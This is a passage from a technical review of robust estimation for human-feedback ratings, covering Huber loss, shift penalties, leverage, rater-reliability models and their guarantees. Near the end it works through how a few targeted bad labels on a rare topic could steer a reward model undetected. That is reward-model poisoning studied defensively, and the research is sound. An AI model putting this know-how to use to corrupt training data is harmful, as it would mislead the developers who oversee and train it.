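For the raters who gave 6.9, 7.0, 7.1, 7.2 and 1.0, the first estimate is the mean, 5.84. With λ = 0.5, every residual exceeds the threshold, so all five raters get a shift: 0.56, 0.66, 0.76 and 0.86 for the sound raters and −4.34 for the fifth. Subtracting these shifts from the ratings and averaging again gives 6.14. The next two estimates are 6.44 and 6.73. At 6.73, the four sound raters are all within 0.5 of the estimate, so their shifts are zero. The procedure converges to 6.925, with a shift of −5.425 for the fifth rater. Starting from 1.0 gives the same answer after about twenty rounds.

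Removing the fifth rater altogether would give 7.05. The remaining bias of 0.125 arises because soft thresholding leaves 0.5 of the fifth rater's residual unexplained. At the solution, the residuals of the four sound raters have to balance this remainder:

4 × (7.05 − μ) = λ

so the bias is λ/4. The bad score doesn't appear in this equation. If the fifth rater had given −100 instead of 1.0, the shift would have been −106.425 and the estimate would still have been 6.925. In effect, the method replaces any very low score with 6.425.

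The formula holds for λ between 0.2 and 4.84. Below 0.2, the rater who gave 7.2 also gets a shift, and as λ approaches zero the estimate approaches the median, 7.0. Above 4.84, no rater gets a shift and the estimate is the mean.

A developer can remove the bias by using the shifts only to flag bad ratings and then refitting without them, which gives 7.05 here. This depends on the flags being right. She and Owen point out that estimating coefficients and identifying outliers are different problems, because the residuals of good and bad ratings could overlap even if we knew the true coefficients.

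The two tasks also favour different thresholds. Kekatos and Giannakis cite 1.34σ as a usual choice, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. This makes the Huber estimate 95% as efficient as least squares on clean, normally distributed data. However, about 18% of sound ratings get a non-zero shift at this threshold, and they would be wrongly flagged if every non-zero shift counted as a flag. She and Owen derive a threshold of about σ√(2 log n) for avoiding false flags among n ratings, which is 3.7σ for 1,000 ratings. They consider it conservative and prefer to tune λ to the data.

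Allowing for shifts doesn't by itself correct a small bias. In the earlier example, where 30% of raters score 0.4 too low, no residual exceeds a threshold of λ = 0.5, so the model assigns no shifts and the estimate is still 0.12 too low. Lowering λ to 0.1 reduces the error to 0.043. But if the honest raters had a typical error of 0.2, the model would then also assign shifts to about 60% of them.

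### A convex form of variance inflation

Variance inflation can also lead to the Huber loss. Give each rater a scale s_i of at least s₀, and minimise

Σ [ r_i²/(2s_i) + s_i/2 ]

The cost of a larger scale now grows linearly instead of logarithmically. With the residual fixed, the slope with respect to s is ½ − r²/(2s²), which is zero at s = |r|, so the solution is s = max(s₀, |r|). Substituting it gives

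- r²/(2s₀) + s₀/2 if |r| ≤ s₀
- |r| if |r| > s₀

Multiplying by s₀ and subtracting s₀²/2 turns this into the Huber loss with λ = s₀. Neither step changes the location of the minimum. With s₀ = 0.5, the estimate from the five raters is again 6.925. Instead of a shift of −5.425, the fifth rater now has a scale of 5.925 and a weight of 0.084 relative to a sound rater. The estimate and the flags are the same in both models, so a developer who uses the Huber loss doesn't have to decide whether a bad rating is shifted or noisy.

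Replacing the logarithmic penalty with a linear one makes the problem convex. The term r²/(2s) is jointly convex in r and s, and remains so when a linear term is added, whereas the logarithm in the likelihood is concave. The linear penalty also keeps the objective from being unbounded, since the sum can't fall below zero even without a floor. As s₀ approaches zero, the estimate becomes the median. But the objective is no longer the likelihood of normally distributed ratings with inflated variances, so its solution isn't a maximum-likelihood estimate under that model.

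### Bounded and redescending influence

*Reconciling Bayesian and frequentist approaches to robustness against outliers* (2024) defines an observation's weight as the slope of the loss at its residual r, divided by r. For the Huber loss, this weight is λ/|r| beyond the threshold. The pull on the estimate is the weight times the residual, so its size is bounded at λ however far away the score is. In the likelihood version of variance inflation, the influence is redescending, meaning that it shrinks towards zero as the score gets further away.

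The table shows how the estimate changes with the fifth rater's score. Both thresholds are 0.5, and the likelihood version starts from the median.

| Fifth rater's score | Mean | Huber loss | Likelihood version of variance inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.425 | 6.925 | 6.925 | 6.925 |
| 6 | 6.84 | 6.925 | 6.987 |
| 5 | 6.64 | 6.925 | 7.019 |
| 1 | 5.84 | 6.925 | 7.040 |
| −100 | −14.36 | 6.925 | 7.049 |

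Both methods have a worst-case bias of 0.125. A rater can cause it with any sufficiently low score under the Huber loss, but needs a carefully chosen score under the likelihood version. The difference matters more when many raters err in the same direction. If 30 of 100 raters score an answer about 6 points too low and the rest are within 0.5 of the truth, the Huber estimate is 0.21 too low and the likelihood estimate only about 0.02.

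This advantage depends on the redescending method finding the right group of raters. In the earlier example, 1,200 colluding raters form the tightest cluster, around 1, while the true value is 7. A Huber fit with a threshold of 1.34 gives about 5.2, so the colluding raters pull the estimate down, but not all the way to their cluster.

### One shift vector per rater

If a dataset records who gave each rating, the model can make a single decision about each rater. Rater j then has a vector of shifts g_j, with one entry for each score, and the penalty is λ‖g_j‖, where ‖g_j‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Statisticians call this a group penalty. With r_j for the vector of the rater's residuals, the solution is

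- g_j = 0 if ‖r_j‖ ≤ λ
- g_j = (1 − λ/‖r_j‖) r_j if ‖r_j‖ > λ

The rule compares ‖r_j‖, the norm of all the rater's residuals, with the threshold. If the norm is at or below the threshold, every shift is zero. If it is above, the rule sets the shifts by scaling all the residuals by the same factor, so the model treats the rater as suspect on every item. Eliminating the shifts gives a Huber loss in ‖r_j‖ instead of |r|.

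Kekatos and Giannakis developed this method for sensor networks. A central computer receives measurements from k sensors, some of which may be broken, jammed, obstructed or observing the wrong scene. Sensor i reports m numbers,

b_i = A_i x + u_i + n_i

where x is the unknown signal, A_i is a known matrix that relates the signal to the sensor's measurements, u_i is the sensor's shift vector and n_i is noise. Each sensor reports fewer numbers than x has entries, so no sensor can determine the signal alone. A rater who sees only a small part of a dataset is in a similar position.

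They begin without noise, where the aim is to find a signal that agrees exactly with as many sensors as possible. This is the problem they prove NP-hard. Its convex relaxation minimises the sum of the lengths of the sensors' residual vectors. With noise, even good sensors have non-zero residuals, so they minimise

½ Σ ‖b_i − A_i x − u_i‖² + λ Σ ‖u_i‖

The algorithm starts with all shifts at zero and fits x by least squares. In each round, it computes each sensor's residual vector, applies the group threshold to get new shifts, subtracts these from the measurements and fits x again. The matrices don't change between rounds, so the algorithm does the most computationally intensive calculation only once. In one set of tests, it took between 16 and 30 rounds on average. Because the problem is convex, the algorithm can't get stuck at a local minimum that isn't global.

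One suggested threshold is the value for single measurements multiplied by √m, since the length of a noise vector grows at that rate. An operator who knows roughly how many sensors are reliable can instead try a range of thresholds and keep the one that flags the expected number.

A noise-free simulation with 16 sensors, four measurements per sensor and 20 unknowns compared the group relaxation with one that treats every measurement separately. With 12 reliable sensors, the group version classified 99.6% of sensors correctly and the separate version 94.6%. With 10, the figures were 67.4% and 46.3%. With eight, both were close to 50%.

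A harder simulation had 80 unknowns and 32 sensors, each with eight noisy measurements. The unreliable sensors reported random numbers unrelated to the signal. The table compares the percentage of sensors each method classified correctly with the percentage that would be correct from classifying every sensor as reliable.

| Reliable sensors | Trust every sensor | Separate shifts | One shift vector per sensor |
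|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 50.0 | 53.2 | 68.7 |
| 20 | 62.5 | 43.9 | 73.9 |
| 24 | 75.0 | 36.0 | 79.6 |
| 28 | 87.5 | 27.9 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 100.0 | 20.1 | 84.4 |

Grouping helps a lot, although the comparison puts separate shifts at a disadvantage, because a sensor counted as correctly classified only if all eight of its measurements were classified correctly. The group method still did worse than trusting every sensor when 28 or more were reliable. With no bad sensors, it flagged about 16% of the good ones.

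The threshold explains most of these false flags. Kekatos and Giannakis set it to σ√m in this test, about the typical length of a sound sensor's noise vector. Fitting 80 unknowns makes the residuals somewhat shorter than the noise, but if the noise is normal, about 17% of sound sensors would still be expected to exceed the threshold. Raising it to 1.34σ√m, which they used in their other noisy tests, would reduce this to about 1% but would also miss more bad sensors. A non-convex version of the penalty classified more sensors correctly in every row.

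### What a shared decision gains and loses

Judging a rater's whole record can reveal a bias that is too small to show in single scores. Suppose honest raters have a typical error of 0.2 and one rater scores every answer about 0.4 too low. A threshold of 0.5 for single scores would catch only about 31% of that rater's scores. But over 20 answers, an honest rater's residual vector has a length of about 0.9, and the biased rater's has a length of about 2.0. A group threshold of 1.3 separates the two almost every time, provided the other raters' scores have already given an accurate estimate of the true scores.

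The same pooling helps a rater who cheats on one answer. The earlier rater misses the truth by 0.3 on 19 answers and by 6 on the twentieth, which gives a residual vector of length 6.14. With a group threshold of 0.5 × √20, or 2.24, every score from that rater gets a weight of 0.36. The bad score then has a pull of 2.2 on its answer, compared with 0.5 if each score had its own shift. The group penalty limits a rater's total pull to 2.24, but the rater can concentrate nearly all of it on one answer.

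Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023), in *Challenges of cellwise outliers*, describe the general problem. They represent data as a table and distinguish outlying rows from outlying cells, which are single entries. Methods that judge whole rows waste good cells, as the shared inflation factor did, and a few bad cells can also affect most rows. If each cell is bad with probability ε, independently of the rest, a row of d cells contains at least one bad cell with probability

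1 − (1 − ε)^d

If each rater gives 15 scores, and each score has an independent 5% chance of being a misclick, about 54% of raters will have at least one bad score. This breaks the assumption of any method that requires most raters to be entirely sound.

One of their methods, cellHandler, examines each row separately and looks for the shifts that would make it consistent with the rest of the data. It penalises the absolute size of each shift, so only a minority of cells move. It identifies the bad cells using correlations between columns, which it takes from a robust estimate of their covariance. It therefore needs more rows than columns, and most human-feedback datasets don't have a complete table of this kind because each rater sees only a few items.

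### Weights on a logarithmic scale

Gao and Fang proposed a third way of writing the idea in 2016, under the name penalized weighted least squares. Instead of a shift or a variance, each observation gets a weight w_i between 0 and 1, and the fit pays a penalty on the logarithm of the weight. With the constants chosen to match the earlier formulas, the objective is

½ Σ w_i² r_i² + s² Σ |log w_i|

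A weight of 1 has a logarithm of zero and adds no penalty. As in the mean-shift model, the absolute value keeps most of the extra unknowns, here the logarithms of the weights, at exactly zero. Most weights are therefore exactly 1, and a weight below 1 flags a rating as suspect. With the residual r fixed, the solution is w = min(1, s/|r|).

This is the likelihood version of variance inflation in another notation, because replacing w² with 1/v turns the objective into s² times the earlier negative log-likelihood. The penalty resembles the convex penalty on shifts, but it doesn't make the joint problem convex, so the false solution at 1.17 remains.

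Gao and Feng (2018), in *Penalized weighted least absolute deviation regression*, use absolute residuals instead of squared ones and penalise |1 − w| instead of |log w|. The solution is w = min(1, λ/|r|), and for large residuals the loss becomes λ − λ²/(2|r|), which never exceeds λ. They also let the penalty vary between observations, so a developer who already has reason to suspect an observation can lower the penalty for reducing its weight.

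To choose λ, Gao and Feng perturb the data with random weights, fit the model twice and measure how far the two sets of flagged observations agree. They repeat this many times and pick the λ with the highest average agreement. A stable set of flags isn't necessarily correct, since a consistent group of dissenting raters would be flagged every time. In a simulation in which 30 of 100 observations had errors on a different scale, their method, the log-weight method and two other robust methods estimated the coefficients about equally well when the underlying noise was normal. With heavy-tailed noise, their method had the smallest median error.

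One advantage of weights over shifts is that they don't require a numerical residual. Luo, Gao and Halabi (2022), in *Penalized weighted proportional hazards model for robust variable selection and outlier detection*, apply the log-weight penalty to survival data, where the weight acts on each patient's hazard, the rate at which the event occurs.

But, as with variance inflation, the fit can depend on where it starts. *High-dimensional outlier detection and variable selection via adaptive weighted mean regression* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2023) puts similar weights inside the Huber loss and alternates between fitting the weights and fitting the coefficients. This leads to a point that neither step can improve, but without further conditions that point may not even be a local minimum.

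## What do the convex relaxations guarantee, and where do they fail?

An algorithm can find the minimum of a convex objective from any starting point, but that minimum may still be far from the truth. When all raters score the same answer, this risk depends on how many raters are bad. When a model predicts scores from each item's features, the risk also depends on which items have bad ratings.

### Exact recovery without noise

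Kekatos and Giannakis prove the conditions under which their method for sensor networks recovers the signal exactly when there is no noise. Suppose s of the k sensors are reliable, and each sensor reports m numbers about a signal with n unknown entries. Even a full search for the signal that agrees with the most sensors could find two signals that each agree with s of them. If s is more than half of k, the two groups of sensors share at least 2s − k members, and both signals fit those members' reports. The answer is therefore unique if and only if every group of 2s − k sensors is enough to determine the whole signal, which requires (2s − k)m to be at least n.

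The convex relaxation, which minimises the sum of the lengths of the residual vectors, needs a stronger condition. If the estimate moves away from the true signal by u, the prediction for sensor i changes by A_i u. A reliable sensor had a residual of zero, so its residual grows to a length of ‖A_i u‖. An unreliable sensor's residual can shrink by at most ‖A_i u‖. The true signal is thus the unique minimum if, for every non-zero u,

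Σ_reliable ‖A_i u‖ > Σ_unreliable ‖A_i u‖

Kekatos and Giannakis prove that the relaxation succeeds in every case with s reliable sensors if and only if this inequality holds for every way of choosing them. They consider the condition impossible to check in practice for given matrices. For matrices of independent, normally distributed numbers, however, they prove that it holds with a probability that approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This requires enough numbers per sensor and a share of reliable sensors above

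(1 + √γ) / 2, where γ = n/(km)

In the noise-free simulation with 16 sensors, γ is 0.31. Uniqueness then requires at least 11 reliable sensors, and the formula for the relaxation requires 13. The relaxation did well with 12 and poorly with 10, so it worked nearly down to the limit for uniqueness. The proof's conditions are much stricter. At the same γ, they require about 450 numbers per sensor if 13 of the 16 are reliable, and 20 per sensor even if 15 are.

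### How much force a manipulated sensor can exert

With noise, exact recovery is no longer possible. Han, Mo and Xie (2015), in *Convex Optimization Based State Estimation against Sparse Integrity Attacks*, ask instead whether an attacker can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The attacker controls p of m sensors and can make them report any values. An estimator is robust in their sense if the damage has a limit that depends only on the genuine measurements. They consider every estimator that minimises

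Σ f_i(y_i − H_i x)

where y_i is the report of sensor i, x is the unknown state, H_i relates the two, and each f_i is convex, symmetric, non-negative and zero at zero. Least squares, the sum of absolute residuals and the convex mean-shift model all have this form.

The result depends on the slope that each loss approaches far from the data:

C_i(u) = lim f_i(t H_i u)/t as t grows

This is the greatest force that sensor i can exert on the estimate in direction u. Under least squares, the force has no limit, so a single bad sensor can move the estimate anywhere. Under the Huber loss, when each sensor reports one number, the limit is λ|H_i u|. Han, Mo and Xie prove that an estimator is robust if all these limits are finite and, in every direction, any p sensors have less combined force than the other m − p. If some p sensors have more combined force than the rest in even one direction, the estimator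 isn't robust. This leaves only the case of equality open.

When all raters score the same answer, every H_i is 1 and the condition becomes p < m/2. The Huber estimate from five raters can therefore withstand two colluding raters, as the median can. But if H_i differs between ratings, a few ratings with large H_i can outweigh many with small H_i.

A combinatorial search doesn't have this weakness. Han, Mo and Xie cite a proof by Fawzi and colleagues that, when there is no noise and each sensor gives one number, such a search can recover the state exactly if and only if every direction affects at least 2p + 1 sensors. This condition depends only on how many sensors each direction affects, whatever the size of H_i. The convex method requires a stricter condition, but it can be solved efficiently.

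### A near-optimal error rate

Even when the damage is bounded, it can be very large, but Dalalyan and Thompson (2019) show in *Outlier-robust estimation of a sparse linear model using ℓ1-penalized Huber's M-estimator* how small the error is under more favourable assumptions. They study linear regression with n observations and p coefficients, only s of them non-zero. An adversary replaces up to o responses with arbitrary values. The estimator minimises the Huber loss plus a penalty on the sum of the coefficients' absolute values.

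If the features are normally distributed and the noise has standard deviation σ, the typical error in predicting a new item's true score is, with high probability, at most a constant times

σ √(s log p / n) + σ (o log n) / n

apart from a factor in the first term that depends on how strongly the features are correlated. The first term would remain even with clean data, and the second is the effect of the corruption. No estimator can do better in the worst case, except for logarithmic factors.

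Earlier analyses of the same estimator gave √(o/n) for the effect of the corruption. If 1% of the responses are corrupt, the new rate is 0.01σ instead of 0.1σ, ignoring constants and logarithms. The improvement comes entirely from Dalalyan and Thompson's proof, which bounds the errors in the coefficients alone, whereas earlier proofs bounded them together with the errors in the shifts. They think the old bounds probably can't be improved if the shifts are also of interest. This method may therefore give a developer good predictions without an equally good list of bad ratings.

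Dalalyan and Thompson say the constants in their theorem are too large to be practically relevant. In their simulation, with 1,000 observations and 100 features, the error did grow in proportion to the share of corrupt responses, up to a quarter of the data.

Two assumptions about the features matter more for human feedback. One is that the adversary changes only the responses. Dalalyan and Thompson sketch the case where the adversary can change the features too. They expect the second term to become about σo^(3/2)/n once observations with extreme feature values are removed, provided that o² is small compared with n. With 100 corrupt observations out of 10,000, which is at the edge of that condition, the term would be 0.1σ instead of 0.01σ. They note that methods designed for corrupt features appear to have faster rates.

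The other assumption, called incoherence, is that no coefficient depends too heavily on a few observations. In the extreme case, each observation has its own coefficient. The data then determine only the sum of the coefficient and the shift, so nobody could tell whether an unusual response reflects an unusual item or a bad rating.

### How a leverage point hides its own error

An observation's leverage is how much its least-squares prediction changes when its response changes by one unit. It lies between 0 and 1 and is high if the observation's features are far from those of the other observations. A high-leverage point can pull the fit so close to itself that its residual stays small.

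Suppose a response's true score is about equal to a single feature x. Four sound ratings of 1.1, 1.9, 3.1 and 3.9 belong to responses with x = 1, 2, 3 and 4. A bad rater gives 0 to a fifth response with x = 12, whose true score is about 12. If we fit a line through the origin to the four sound ratings alone, its slope is 0.993.

Least squares on all five ratings gives a slope of 0.171. The bad rating's residual is −2.06, which is smaller in size than the residuals of the sound ratings at x = 3 (2.59) and x = 4 (3.21). The Huber loss with λ = 0.5 does even worse, with a slope of 0.035. The bad rating's residual is −0.42, and because its size is below the threshold, the rating gets an estimated shift of zero and is masked. All four sound ratings are swamped, with estimated shifts from 0.57 to 3.26.

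No other threshold λ would flag the bad rating. A rating pulls on the slope with a force of at most λ|x|, which is 12λ for the bad rating and 10λ for the four sound ones combined. If the bad rating's residual exceeded λ, the sound ratings couldn't balance its pull, so the slope must change until the residual is at most λ. This is the condition from Han, Mo and Xie with p = 1. The bad rater can therefore produce any slope by changing the rating. For example, a score of −1,200 gives a slope of about −100. If the bad response had x = 4 instead of 12, the original score of 0 would get a shift of −3.21 and the slope would be 0.927.

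She and Owen use a lower threshold, λ√(1 − h_i), for an observation with leverage h_i. In the example, the bad rating has a leverage of 0.83, so its maximum force falls from 12λ to about 5λ and the slope recovers to 0.910. But if a second rater also gives 0 to a response with x = 12, each bad rating has a leverage of only 0.45, because the two share their influence on the fit. Their combined force can then reach 17.8λ, compared with 9.8λ for the sound ratings, and the fit fails again.

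She and Owen found the same failure in an artificial dataset that Hawkins, Bradu and Kass built in 1984 to test outlier detection. Of its 75 observations, the first ten are leverage points with responses shifted by 10, and the next four are leverage points with correct responses. Even with leverage-adjusted thresholds, soft thresholding estimated shifts between −7.6 and −9.7 for the four good leverage points and no shift for the ten bad observations. Changing λ didn't help, since the four good points were wrongly flagged as outliers at every relevant value. She and Owen report that the convex penalty "hardly works for any benchmark dataset" in the field, and they give the Huber estimator's breakdown point in regression as zero.

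This is consistent with the rate that Dalalyan and Thompson prove. The breakdown point of zero applies when a bad observation can have any features. Their rate assumes independent, normally distributed features, which make extreme leverage very unlikely when there are many more observations than relevant features.

### What hard thresholding repairs

Hard thresholding also sets the shift to zero if the residual is within λ, but otherwise sets it to the whole residual. It corresponds to the fixed penalty for each nonzero shift that the convex penalty replaced, so the loss for one observation is r²/2 up to |r| = λ and λ²/2 beyond it. Because the loss is constant beyond λ, a flagged observation has no influence on the fit, whatever its features.

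In the example with one bad rating, hard thresholding reverses which of the two fits has the lower loss. The Huber loss is 5.85 at the correct slope of 0.993 and 4.41 at 0.035, because it heavily penalizes the bad rating's large residual. Under hard thresholding with λ = 0.5, the loss is 0.14 at 0.993, where only the bad rating has to be shifted. The loss is 0.50 at a slope of zero, which fits the bad rating exactly but requires shifting all four sound ratings.

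On the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data, She and Owen replaced soft thresholding with hard thresholding and otherwise kept the same algorithm. The modified algorithm found all ten bad observations, with estimated shifts between 9.7 and 10.8, and flagged none of the others.

Their larger simulations compared hard thresholding with established robust methods but didn't include soft thresholding. They generated 1,000 observations, placed the bad observations together at a leverage point and added 5 to their responses. The table shows the percentage of bad observations that each method missed in the setting with 15 features and the most extreme leverage.

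| Bad observations | Hard thresholding | MM-estimator | Gervini and Yohai's method | Least trimmed squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.4 | 96.0 | 24.1 | 100.0 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 12.2 | 89.5 |
| 50 | 0.7 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Hard thresholding flagged between 0.7% and 2.1% of the good observations, usually slightly more than the other methods. She and Owen accept this because missing bad observations (masking) can grossly distort a fit, while flagging good ones (swamping) often just wastes data. With 200 bad observations, hard thresholding still found all of them in only 49% of the simulations. All the methods had small coefficient errors, so the differences in the table are more about flagging than prediction.

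### What a non-convex penalty costs

The flat part of the loss makes false solutions a problem again. The table uses the earlier example with one bad rating and λ = 0.5.

| Method | Slope | Sound ratings flagged | Bad rating flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.171 | – | – |
| Soft thresholding, any start | 0.035 | 4 of 4 | No |
| Hard thresholding, starting from least squares | 0.171 | 4 of 4 | Yes |
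| Hard thresholding, starting from the median of y/x | 0.993 | 0 of 4 | Yes |

At the least-squares slope, every residual exceeds the threshold, so hard thresholding flags all five ratings. No ratings remain to change the slope, and the algorithm stops. If it starts instead from the median of the five ratios y/x, which is 0.975, it is close enough to the true slope to separate the bad rating from the rest.

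A good starting fit is much harder to find when there are many features. According to She and Owen, the computation required by the most robust preliminary methods grows exponentially with the number of features, and 15 features is already a lot for them. In their simulations with 50 features, they used a faster method by Peña and Yohai, which performed well but may not have a high breakdown point. Hard thresholding may not correct a failed preliminary fit. It succeeded on the Hawkins, Bradu and Kass data without a robust start, but She and Owen warn against expecting this in general.

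Starting from the convex solution isn't always safe either. Kekatos and Giannakis propose a penalty that grows with the logarithm of each residual's length. They minimise it by solving a series of convex problems in which each sensor's weight is 1/(‖r_i‖ + δ), where r_i is the sensor's previous residual and δ is a small constant. They suggest starting from the solution of the unweighted convex problem. In the regression example, that solution is a slope of zero, because the bad rating's pull of 12 outweighs the combined pull of 10. The bad rating then has no residual and gets the largest weight, so reweighting reinforces the error.

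Tuning λ is also difficult. Ordinary cross-validation chooses the value that gives the best predictions on held-out data, but a large prediction error can come from wrong coefficients or a bad held-out response. She and Owen avoid this problem by transforming the data so that the coefficients drop out and only the shifts remain. They then choose λ with a modified Bayesian information criterion, which favors a close fit and penalizes each shift. In this search, they assume that fewer than half of the observations are bad.

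### Finding the relevant features

Some applications require identifying which coefficients are non-zero, which is called support recovery. Dalalyan and Thompson cite a 2013 result by Chen, Caramanis and Mannor that no method minimising a convex loss plus a convex penalty can recover the support consistently if an adversary corrupts whole observations. Dalalyan and Thompson's own guarantee is compatible with this because it assumes the adversary corrupts only the responses, and it concerns the size of the error, not the support.

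Chen and colleagues recommend changing the calculation instead of the penalty. Least squares relies on sums of products of features and responses, and a single huge product can dominate a sum. Their method uses trimmed sums, which leave out the most extreme products.

Another approach is to look for an invex relaxation instead of a convex one. A differentiable function is invex if every point with zero slope is a global minimum. An invex loss can flatten out for large residuals, which a convex loss can't do, and still have no false minimum. But a sum of invex functions isn't always invex. The logarithmic loss from the variance-inflation model is invex for a single rater, yet the total for five raters had a false minimum at 1.17. An invex relaxation therefore needs a proof that the whole objective is invex, under stated conditions on the data.

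### Leverage in a reward model

The theorems above concern linear models with given features, so applying them to reward models is an inference. The closest match is a reward model in which only the output layer is still being trained. The score is then w'φ, where φ is the network's fixed internal representation of a response and w holds the weights of the output layer. For one preference label, the features are the difference d between the representations of the chosen and the rejected response. The log-likelihood is concave in w, so fitting it is a convex problem, and the label pulls on w with a force of

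(1 − σ(m)) d

where m is the margin. The first factor can't exceed 1, so the force is bounded, as it is with the Huber loss. But it still grows with the length of d, so a label on an unusual comparison can have more influence than many labels on ordinary ones.

Rare prompts could act as leverage points even if d has an ordinary length. Suppose 10 of 100,000 labels concern one topic, and a rater targeting that topic supplied six of them. If some direction of w affects only those ten comparisons, the other 99,990 labels don't constrain the fit in that direction. If the ten comparisons also have similar features, the fit follows the six bad labels, although they make up only 0.006% of the dataset. Changing the penalty can't make up for the missing honest labels. The combinatorial condition of Fawzi and colleagues would fail too, because tolerating six manipulated measurements requires at least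 13 that depend on the direction.

Developers usually train the rest of the network as well, which removes the guarantee that comes with convexity. Training can then also change φ to fit the labels. If the network learns a separate direction for a rare prompt, it approaches the extreme case in which each coefficient affects only one observation. The margin then agrees with the bad label, so a method that flags conflicts between labels and margins misses it.

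## How can rater reliability be learned from pairwise comparisons?

Even when a reward model has fitted a bad label, the rater's other labels may show that the rater is unreliable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) shows, for patient records, how to estimate each observer's error rates from the entries they made, even when nobody knows the correct ones.

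Their model treats the correct answer to each question as a hidden variable. Each rater has a table of error rates, like the ones that Huang and colleagues estimate. Expectation-maximisation (EM) fits the model by alternating two steps, which Toloka's *crowdkit.aggregation.classification.dawid skene.DawidSkene* describes in the documentation for a software version of the method:

- The expectation step takes the current error rates and computes the probability of each possible correct answer.
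- The maximisation step takes these probabilities and re-estimates the error rates.

Suppose three raters, whose estimated accuracies are currently 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, compare A with B. The first picks A and the other two pick B. If A and B are equally likely to be better beforehand, the probability of these votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if A is better and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if B is better. The probability that A is better is therefore 0.8, although a majority vote would choose B. The next step credits the first rater with 0.8 of a correct answer and the other two with 0.2 each. Each rater's new accuracy is their average credit over all their answers. These are the two steps of EM, which Dawid and Skene call a "slow but sure" way to find maximum-likelihood estimates.

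The method fails if each pair has only one label. When a rater with an estimated accuracy of 0.7 is the only person to judge a pair, their answer has a 0.7 probability of being correct. Averaging these probabilities gives an accuracy of 0.7 again, so the estimate never changes. The Bradley-Terry model avoids this problem because it links different pairs through the items they share.

### Reversed votes and noisy votes

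Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, combined the two ideas in a model called Crowd-BT. Rater k reports the true preference with probability η_k and the opposite preference otherwise, so

P(k prefers A to B) = η_k σ(r_A − r_B) + (1 − η_k) σ(r_B − r_A)

A perfect rater has η = 1. A rater who answers at random has η = 0.5, which makes the probability of either label 0.5 whatever the scores are, so that rater's labels don't affect the fit. At η = 0, each label counts as the opposite label from a perfect rater, so Chen and colleagues can recover information from raters who are consistently wrong.

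The Boltzmann-rational model, which Shejole and colleagues use, multiplies the score difference by a reliability b_s instead:

P(s prefers w to l) = σ(b_s (r_w − r_l))

The models differ most on easy comparisons. The table compares a Crowd-BT rater with η = 0.8 and a Boltzmann-rational rater with b = 0.57, who behave identically when the score gap is 1. It also shows the slope of the log-likelihood, which measures how strongly a label favoring the worse item affects the estimated score difference.

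| Score gap | Chance of a correct choice, Crowd-BT | Chance of a correct choice, Boltzmann | Pull of a wrong label, Crowd-BT | Pull of a wrong label, Boltzmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 64% | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 77% | 85% | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 80% | 95% | 0.02 | 0.54 |

A Crowd-BT rater gets a fifth of even the most obvious comparisons wrong, so a wrong answer there is treated as a slip and has almost no influence on the scores (its influence is redescending). A Boltzmann-rational rater rarely errs on obvious comparisons, so a wrong answer there has a strong influence, though never more than b. The Boltzmann-rational model has the advantage that finding the scores is a convex problem when the reliabilities are known, which isn't true of Crowd-BT.

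For a fixed number of labels, covering more pairs instead of repeating them can improve the ranking with little loss of accuracy in the reliability estimates. Chen and colleagues simulated 100 raters who gave 4,000 labels about 100 items. The labels covered 4,000 pairs once, 400 pairs ten times or 200 pairs twenty times. Crowd-BT ordered 95.5%, 89.3% and 79.3% of item pairs correctly, compared with 84.9%, 80.3% and 74.5% for plain Bradley-Terry. The correlation between estimated and true rater quality was at least 0.95 in all three cases.

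Chen and colleagues got these figures from slightly regularised fits, because the Bradley-Terry likelihood may have no finite maximum. If one group of items wins every comparison with another, moving the two groups' scores further apart always improves the fit. The regularisation prevents this by adding an imaginary item that wins once and loses once against every real item.

### How reliability relates to variance

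The Boltzmann-rational model is closely related to variance inflation. In a Thurstone model, a rater perceives each item's score with a normally distributed error and picks the item that seems better. If the errors have standard deviation τ_s, the difference between two perceived scores has standard deviation √2 τ_s, and

P(s prefers w to l) = Φ((r_w − r_l) / (√2 τ_s))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each rater their own noise level in this way. Setting b_s = 1/τ_s puts the reliability in the same place as in the Boltzmann-rational model, which has the same form with a logistic curve instead of a normal one. If a sound rater has b = 1, the inflation factor is v = 1/b².

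| Reliability b | Noise variance compared with a sound rater | Chance of choosing the better item at a score gap of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.62 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.50 |
| −1 | No variance gives this | 0.27 |

More noise moves b towards zero but never below it, because a standard deviation can't be negative. A rater who picks the worse item 73% of the time is informative in the wrong direction rather than noisy. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* handles such raters separately by giving them reversed scores C − r, where C is a constant. The constant cancels in any comparison, so reversing the scores has the same effect as making b negative.

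Chen and colleagues object that models with only a variance term can't distinguish malicious raters from random ones. They compared both approaches on 12,728 judgments of which of two texts was harder to read. Crowd-BT ordered up to 69.8% of text pairs correctly, the variance model 68.6% and plain Bradley-Terry 68.2%. Taking a majority vote on each pair first gave 67.0%. The gain was modest, but they describe these raters as good overall, so there were probably few inverted raters to correct.

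### Two mirror-image solutions

Allowing negative reliabilities makes the sign of the scores ambiguous. If we change the sign of every score and every reliability, each product b_s(r_w − r_l) stays the same, and so does the likelihood. The same happens in Crowd-BT if we change the sign of every score and replace every η with 1 − η. For example, if 70 raters prefer clear answers and 30 prefer confusing ones, the model fits equally well whether clear answers are better and 30 raters are inverted, or confusing answers are better and 70 raters are inverted, and collecting more labels can't resolve this.

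The usual solution is to assume that most raters are right. Chen and colleagues start with η = 1 for everyone and estimate the scores first, which gives the plain Bradley-Terry ranking. Later updates improve on this ranking but tend to keep its direction. They tested the approach on 100 simulated raters, each with a different chance of reporting the true preference. The table shows the share of item pairs in the correct order. In the last column, each rater's starting value is their accuracy on five gold items, which are comparisons with known answers.

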